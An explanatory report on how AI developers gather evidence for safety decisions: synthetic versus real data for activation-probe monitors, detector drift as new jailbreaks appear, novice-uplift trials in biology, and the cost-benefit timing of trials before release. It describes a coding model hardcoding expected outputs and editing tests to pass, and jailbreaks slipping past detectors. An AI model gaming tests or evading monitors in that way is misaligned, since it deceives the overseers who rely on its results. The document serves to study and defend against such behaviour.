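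Developers can also check generated examples before training on them. A check helps if it brings in information the generator lacks, such as whether code passes tests withheld from the generator. But checking can't add kinds of examples that the generator never produces. A check by a similar language model may also fail to remove bad examples, because both models can make the same mistakes.

### Monitors that learn from generated examples

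Many monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a conversation. They need almost no extra computation because they use activity the model has already produced. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

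Synthetic training data can work well for probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of which contained natural text. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of medium-sized language models doing the same task, with about a millionth of the computation.

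Half of the cases in those test sets were high-stakes, far more than in ordinary traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 96% of the probe's alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, with a larger model or a person checking what they flag.

GPT-4o also labeled the test sets, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human reviewers largely agreed with the labels, which makes this less of a concern. The probes sometimes behaved oddly, though. One flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

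*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares generated training samples with real ones for three targets: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Probes trained on real samples of the same kind as the test cases reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated samples of that kind reached 0.84 to 0.96. The AUROC with generated samples was lowest for instruction-following, where adding more samples of the same kind did not close the gap. Part of the real samples' advantage may come from sharing sources, and therefore quirks, with the test cases.

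More generated data sometimes made a probe worse. When one generator received only a general description of instruction-following, increasing the number of samples from 80 to 590 lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71. Real samples helped even when the probe was not trained on them. Having a language model read some of them and write the generator's instructions raised the AUROC by up to 0.23.

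Instruction-following was difficult because the failures have little in common. A model may refuse a harmless request, or repeat an old answer after the user has supplied a new document, and examples of one failure barely help a probe detect the other. High-stakes situations are more alike. A probe trained on one kind of generated high-stakes sample scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. A team can run this check before it has any real traffic to see whether it needs every kind of example or just a few.

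More extreme generated examples are not necessarily more useful. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered a model's internal activity to make it write toxic, false or flattering replies. They trained detectors on these replies and tested the detectors on the original datasets' test cases. Only 29 of 112 versions beat a detector trained on replies from a model that was prompted, not steered, to misbehave. Stronger steering produced clearer violations but less variety.

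Another way to get examples is to provoke the actual model into misbehaving. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a small coding model that sometimes took shortcuts, such as hardcoding the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. The model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts when it had neutral instructions and could not edit the tests. To get more examples, the researchers either let it edit the tests and told it to pass "by any means necessary", or told it that printing the expected outputs would count as success. They collected 173,561 attempts, both honest and dishonest.

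Such examples are off-policy, meaning they don't come from the model's ordinary behavior, so a detector might have learned to recognize the unusual instructions instead of the cheating. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the detectors still scored 0.96 to 1.00 on attempts made without the permissive instructions. The same model wrote the code in both cases, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be from invented examples.

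### Drift and repair

A monitor that works at launch can fail later because people find new ways to misuse the system. This is called drift, and it makes training data go out of date, much like old chat logs. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied drift in jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests despite its safety training. They trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

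Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, without any new human labels. This worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. It fails on completely new kinds of attack, which the detector may label harmless and then learn to ignore.

For those attacks, Piet and colleagues attached each suspected jailbreak to questions known to be harmful and checked whether a model answered them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new kinds that the detector did not. They simulated part of the timing from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, so drift in real traffic could be faster or slower.

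Changing the monitored model can also worsen a probe's performance. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models and then updated the models. Compressing the models rarely affected the probes' performance. After further training, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the tests.

The models still represented what the probes were trained to detect, but in a slightly different form. Realigning the models' old and new internal activity fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, without any new labels. A team should therefore try realignment before paying for labels, although it can't help a probe detect a kind of misuse that was missing from the probe's training data.

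Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested repair with fresh labels. They added probes to an existing safety classifier to estimate when its verdict was wrong, and then mixed a new category of harm into its traffic. The repair had four steps:

1. An alarm goes off when the probes estimate that errors have become more common.
2. The team labels 300 fresh cases and retrains the probes.
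3. It tests them on another 300 labeled cases. It accepts the repair if the share of violations caught and the share of harmless cases blocked are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift.
4. If the repair fails, the team labels more cases, up to 1,200 for retraining. If that fails too, it retrains the classifier itself.

This repaired 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. Allowing up to 3,720 labels repaired only eight more, so a shortage of labels didn't cause most of the remaining failures. The repairs also helped less than the count of 79 suggests. The share of violations caught improved in only 44 of those episodes, and the median change was 1.4 points, because many monitors had lost little to begin with. A model judge supplied the labels, so the study doesn't show how well the repaired monitors would match human decisions.

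In a separate test, the alarm typically went off when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. Serious misuse is usually much rarer than that, so a team also needs user reports or random human reviews to find the first cases.

### What one more real example is worth

A real example is the better purchase if it improves the system more than the generated examples the same money would buy. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it costs about $1.30 for a person to judge which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and about one cent to generate a pair of replies and have a model judge them. At those prices, one human example has to improve the system at least as much as 127 generated ones.

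Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured this exchange rate for fact-checking and for questions about a text. Replacing up to 90% of the human training examples with generated ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. They then added 200 human examples to generated sets and estimated how many extra generated ones would have had the same effect:

| Dataset | Generated examples that match 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
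|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1 |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 |

If a human example costs 127 times as much as a synthetic one, human examples would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA. This comparison is rough because the prices come from a different task and the generator was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A better generator could reduce the number of synthetic examples needed to match one human example.

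Banerjee and colleagues compared human and generated data by spending equal amounts on each for three small models. Up to $1,000, generated data did at least as well every time. At $13,000, human data beat the best result from generated data for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summarizing. The model judge that scored the results agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but it may still favor writing typical of language models.

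Training on a small amount of human data could even make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 human examples, and 53% after 12,000. Mixing human and generated data didn't help either, but every mixture contained about 9,500 human examples or more. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Ashok and May's finding that adding as few as 125 human examples to a generated set helps.

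Another real example helps a monitor most when it shows a kind of misuse that the generator doesn't write. The shop's monitor won't learn about slow deception from blunt demands, however many it trains on. A few real examples can help a lot. Checkervarty's probes made half of their possible gain on a typical kind of conversation after about 9 to 17 real samples of it, and McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved with 32 real samples. Another real example adds little to training if the generator already covers that kind of misuse well.

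The shop also needs real cases for testing. If it has 60 real fraud attempts and trains on all of them, it can test the monitor only on generated ones. If it keeps 30 for testing and the monitor catches all 30, it can conclude that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% of such attempts.

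## Cost, delay and the order in which to buy evidence

Human ratings, real training examples and trials with users all come out of the same budget, and a trial can take longer than a developer will wait. A team therefore has to decide what to buy first and whether some evidence will arrive too late to be useful. A 2025 trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work shows what a large real-world study costs and what it can add to cheaper tests.

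### A result that surprised the experts

AI models might help untrained people misuse biology. The cheapest way to investigate this is to ask the models written questions. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virologists by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that answers experts' questions well may still not help a beginner much in a laboratory.

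Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks, without instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks, which served as a safer stand-in for skills needed to build a virus.

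Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
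|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most of them expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists were the furthest off, although there were only 17 of them.

The trial was too small to rule out a difference from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

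Results on smaller pieces of the work were more favorable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An overseer can therefore rule out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on people like these, but not a modest one.

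### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with and without AI, but on tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, mostly did one long task each. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

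Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had scores from experts working without AI on four problem sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

Both studies used real people and models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They differed most obviously in their environment, since one used a set of problems with known answers and the other used a physical laboratory. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain disappeared because the work became physical. But it shows that replacing a simulated user with a real one may not be enough if the environment remains artificial.

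The gap between benchmarks and real work also appears outside biology and in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its benchmark index.

### Why a trial may understate the risk

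The result of a trial like this depends on both what a model can do and how well people use it. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. People who spent longer learning to use the models might therefore have benefited more from them.

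The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined one of the trial's tasks, part of which participants could plan entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having completed the planning, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan and that the models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, or 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Lack of manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

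The cause of the failures affects how long the trial's result will stay current. Advice can improve with the next model, so a result that depends on it may soon be out of date. If poor manual skill had caused most of the failures, a better chatbot might have changed little, and the result could have held for years. In the earlier forecasting study, the median forecaster who had seen the 2025 results still expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

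Other features of the trial could make it overstate the risk. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than in reality, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. METR says it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. The trial also doesn't establish how much AI helps experts, who may be better at spotting wrong advice and asking useful follow-up questions.

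### Costs in money and time

The trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with two sets of biology questions that developers use to test models. One cost an estimated $0.4 million to create and the other $2.9 million. A good synthetic test can therefore cost as much as a large trial.

Question sets and trials differ mainly in the cost of reuse. A developer can run an old set of questions on a new model for very little money, but a new trial needs new participants. METR replies that a test loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which now often happens within months. The test can still show which of two models knows more, but it no longer provides reassurance about risk.

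METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year. Even small studies can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Four new frontier models came out during Hong and colleagues' trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. This kept the trial closer to what people outside it could use, but the result covered a changing mixture of models. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. Changes to the model during a study were one of the interviewees' main difficulties. One remedy is to use the same version for the whole study, even if it is out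 of date by the end.

Testing before release runs on a much shorter schedule. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) appeared on September 1, and METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic gave the testers ten business days of access to each model. An eight-week trial would not have fitted into that time, even with participants ready to start.

Waiting can also make a study impossible to repeat. In early 2025, a METR trial found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August, METR began a second trial, in which 57 programmers submitted their own tasks and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. By then, many programmers didn't want to do half their work without it. METR (2026) reports that some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't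 want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

The second trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time. In its raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new ones, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers these results very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. A team that will need to know how people manage without a system should measure this before those people depend on it.

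METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model and had them all spend eight hours speeding up the same program. Participants with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. This design measures the difference between the two models, not what either adds to unaided work. That difference may be what the team needs to decide whether to release the newer model.

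### When a late result is still useful

Evidence that arrives after a release is valuable only if the developer can still change something. In the earlier release example, the model has an 8% chance of being bad, and releasing it without evidence is worth 1.2 on average. The real trial adds 6.28 if the team sees the result before release.

If the team sees the result afterward, the trial can affect only the benefit and harm still to come. Let s be the share of both that the team can still change. Then

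value of a late trial = s × 6.28

At a price of 3, the trial is worth buying only if s is above 48%. s may be close to zero for a model whose weights (its learned numbers) anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards.

Suppose the model will be in use for 27 weeks before a successor replaces it, and the trial takes eight of those weeks, or about 30%. Suppose also that benefit and harm build up at a steady rate and stop if the developer withdraws the model. The table shows the average payoff after subtracting the cost of any trial.

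| Plan | 8% chance the model is bad | 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a trial | 1.2 | −6.5 |
| Wait for the trial, then decide | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Release now and withdraw if the trial fails | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Release downloadable weights now and run the trial anyway | −1.8 | −9.5 |

Releasing the safer model during the trial is slightly better than waiting. The team should wait to release the riskier one, because it would do more harm than good on average during those eight weeks.

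The small advantage of early release depends on harm building up evenly. If half of a bad model's harm occurred in its first eight weeks, releasing the safer model early would lose 1.2 on average before the trial ended, and the team should wait for the trial's results before releasing that model too. Releasing it to only a small group of users would reduce this loss. Paskov and colleagues list phased release as a possible remedy for difficulties in running trials, since people who receive the model first can be compared with those who receive it later.

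A slow response reduces a trial's value just as a slow result does. If the developer needs another 12 weeks to act after a failed trial, only seven of the 27 weeks remain, and the trial is worth 0.26 × 6.28, or 1.6, which is less than it costs. METR notes that teams of engineers have probably taken months to build filters for dangerous biology requests, and recommends that developers have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

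METR also proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the release schedule. Quick tests would cover each release, and the trials would show whether those tests were still reliable. METR limits this proposal to cases where developers can largely reverse a release and can tolerate the risk until the next trial, so it would not suit a model that might cause a catastrophe in its first week.

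### Simulate first

Now suppose the team can see all the evidence before release and has a free simulation as well as the trial. The simulation passes every good model. It also passes a share b of bad models because it cannot detect their faults. If 8% of 1,000 models are bad, 920 good ones and 80b bad ones pass.

The team should reject every model that fails, since all of those are bad. If it then runs the real trial on the ones that pass, and the trial still catches 90% of bad models and passes 90% of good ones, it prevents 72b bad releases, which would have cost 100 each, and blocks 92 good ones, which would have been worth 10 each. Averaged over all 1,000 models, it adds

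7.2b − 0.92

per model. If the team has to book the trial before it sees the simulation's result, it pays the price of 3 every time, and the trial is worth buying when b is above 54%. If the team can wait, it pays only for models that pass, and the break-even point falls slightly, to 53%.

The next table shows how much each plan improves on releasing every model without evidence, after paying for the trial.

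| Bad models the simulation misses (b) | Simulation only | Simulation, then a trial after a pass | Trial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Running the simulation first is never worse than going straight to the trial, because the simulation is free and raises no false alarms. The trial becomes a better use of money as the simulation misses more bad models. If b is below about 13%, even a free trial is useless. The simulation would leave so few bad models that a failed trial would more likely than not be a false alarm, and the team should release the model anyway.

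These figures assume that the trial is independent of the simulation. Participants with assigned tasks may miss the same faults that simulated users miss. If the trial caught only half of the bad models that the simulation had missed, b would have to be about 98% for the trial to be worth its price. A team should therefore choose the trial that differs most from its simulation where the simulation is doubtful. If simulated customers are too cooperative, for example, the team should recruit impatient people with something at stake, even if that means fewer participants.

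### Keeping money to measure the blind share

The team doesn't know b, but suppose it thinks 20% and 80% are equally likely. The average is 50%, so its best plan is to rely on the simulation alone, and that plan is worth 4.0. If the team knew b, it would skip the trial at 20% and buy it at 80%, which would raise the average value of its plan to 4.9. Learning b is therefore worth about 0.9 for one release, which may not cover the cost of a study. Over ten similar releases it is worth about 9, the price of three trials.

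To estimate b, the team needs to test the simulation on known failures. The most obvious source, a list of problems that users reported after release, is misleading if the simulation had already screened those models. Every problem it caught would have been fixed or kept from release, so the list would contain only problems it missed, and the estimate would be 100% however good the simulation was.

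The team can avoid this in two ways. It can test the simulation on failures from models the simulation never screened, such as those released before it was built. Or it can occasionally run a real study on a model regardless of the simulation's result, and count how many of the faults the study finds had also appeared in the simulation. The second option means spending money on some models that have already failed the simulation, which looks wasteful if the team considers only one release.

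A handful of cases won't be enough to decide whether to buy the trial. If the simulation misses six of ten known failures, b could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which extends well below and well above the break-even point. If it misses 30 of 40, the range is 59% to 87%, and the team can conclude that the trial is worth buying. The team will need to repeat this check when the models or the simulation change.

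### Sharing a trial between releases

METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for the participants to use is straightforward. If three releases share a trial, the cost per release falls from 3 to 1, and the break-even value of b falls from 54% to 27%. Companies could also pool their money, or government institutes could run the trials.

Sharing a trial saves less if each developer wants an answer about its own model. Participants in the 2025 trial could switch between models from three companies, so it measured the effect of having access to all of them. Testing each model separately would require many more people, and the trial was already too small to detect a doubling in success. Sharing therefore works best for questions whose answers apply to several models, such as how well novices do without AI, or whether models that score highly on written questions also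 give more practical help.

A pilot can prevent some of the waste. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilot studies would have given a more realistic estimate of how many novices would succeed. With that estimate, they could have recruited more people, allowed more time, or chosen a main outcome that more participants could reach.

### Deciding in advance what would change the decision

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. They then asked how various trial results would change that estimate.

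| Trial result | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.3% |
| The actual result | 0.2% |
| Imagined repeat: 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Imagined repeat: 50% succeed | 1.3% |

Suppose an overseer would require stronger safeguards if the risk were above 0.5%. The actual result wouldn't have changed that decision, but either of the imagined ones would have, so the trial could have been worth buying. An overseer who would act only above 2% should have saved the money, because none of these results would have been enough. (These are opinions about all human-caused outbreaks, so they are a rough guide to the risk from AI.)

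Such limits are best settled before the data arrive, because a team that wants to release its model can later find reasons to discount an unwelcome result. Every real study offers some, such as student participants, an old model or a small sample. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to present the gains on single steps as the main finding. A developer can likewise write down in advance which results would lead it to release, restrict or withdraw a model.

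The same exercise shows when to stop testing. Suppose the simulation misses 80% of bad models, and a model has passed both the simulation and the trial. The chance that it is bad is about 0.8%. Even if it then failed a second, independent trial of the same quality, that chance would rise to only 6.5%, still below the break-even point of 9.1%. The team would release the model either way, so it shouldn't pay for the second trial. A different kind of study could still be informative if it might reveal faults the first trial couldn't.

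### What laws and company frameworks ask for

According to Paskov and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report publicly on their safety evaluations. Developers have also adopted their own safety frameworks, in which they voluntarily commit to risk thresholds based on evaluations.

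Rules that require a model to be evaluated don't necessarily require anyone to observe people using it. Paskov and colleagues say that the methods behind these rules largely compare AI systems with one another and often fail to measure how they affect users. Outside testing before release doesn't necessarily measure those effects either. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Its evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

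Developers have sometimes used trials with people anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices were one reason it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

Public reporting would make such trials more useful to others, but reports may be withheld or incomplete. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and three of those studies were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. For safety reasons, published studies often leave out important details of their methods.

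A regulator that wanted real-world evidence would need to ask for it specifically and allow time to collect it. Requiring a trial of eight weeks before every release would delay each model by at least eight weeks, and a developer might respond with a study too small to find anything. Requiring shared trials on a fixed schedule would avoid the delay, but the evidence still has to come before any release that nobody can undo.
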